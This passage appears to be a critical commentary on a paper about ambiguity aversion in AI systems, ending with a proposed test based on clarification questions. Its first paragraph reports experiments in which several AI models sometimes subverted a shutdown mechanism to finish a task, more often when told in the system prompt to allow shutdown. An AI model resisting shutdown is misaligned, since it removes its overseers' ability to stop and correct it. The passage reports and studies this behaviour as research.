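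Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's messages. This behaviour is a reason to take shutdown seriously, but it isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion, because a system that valued finishing the task would behave the same way.

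A better test would offer a system clarification before it acts and vary how much it knows about the source's reliability. A maxmin agent with full updating would accept an answer that is right 60% of the time, which it can safely ignore, but might give up some reward to avoid an answer of unknown reliability. The theory applies more directly to systems designed to hold sets of hypotheses about a user and decide when to ask questions. Their update rule can determine whether they avoid asking, ignore the answer or do nothing.
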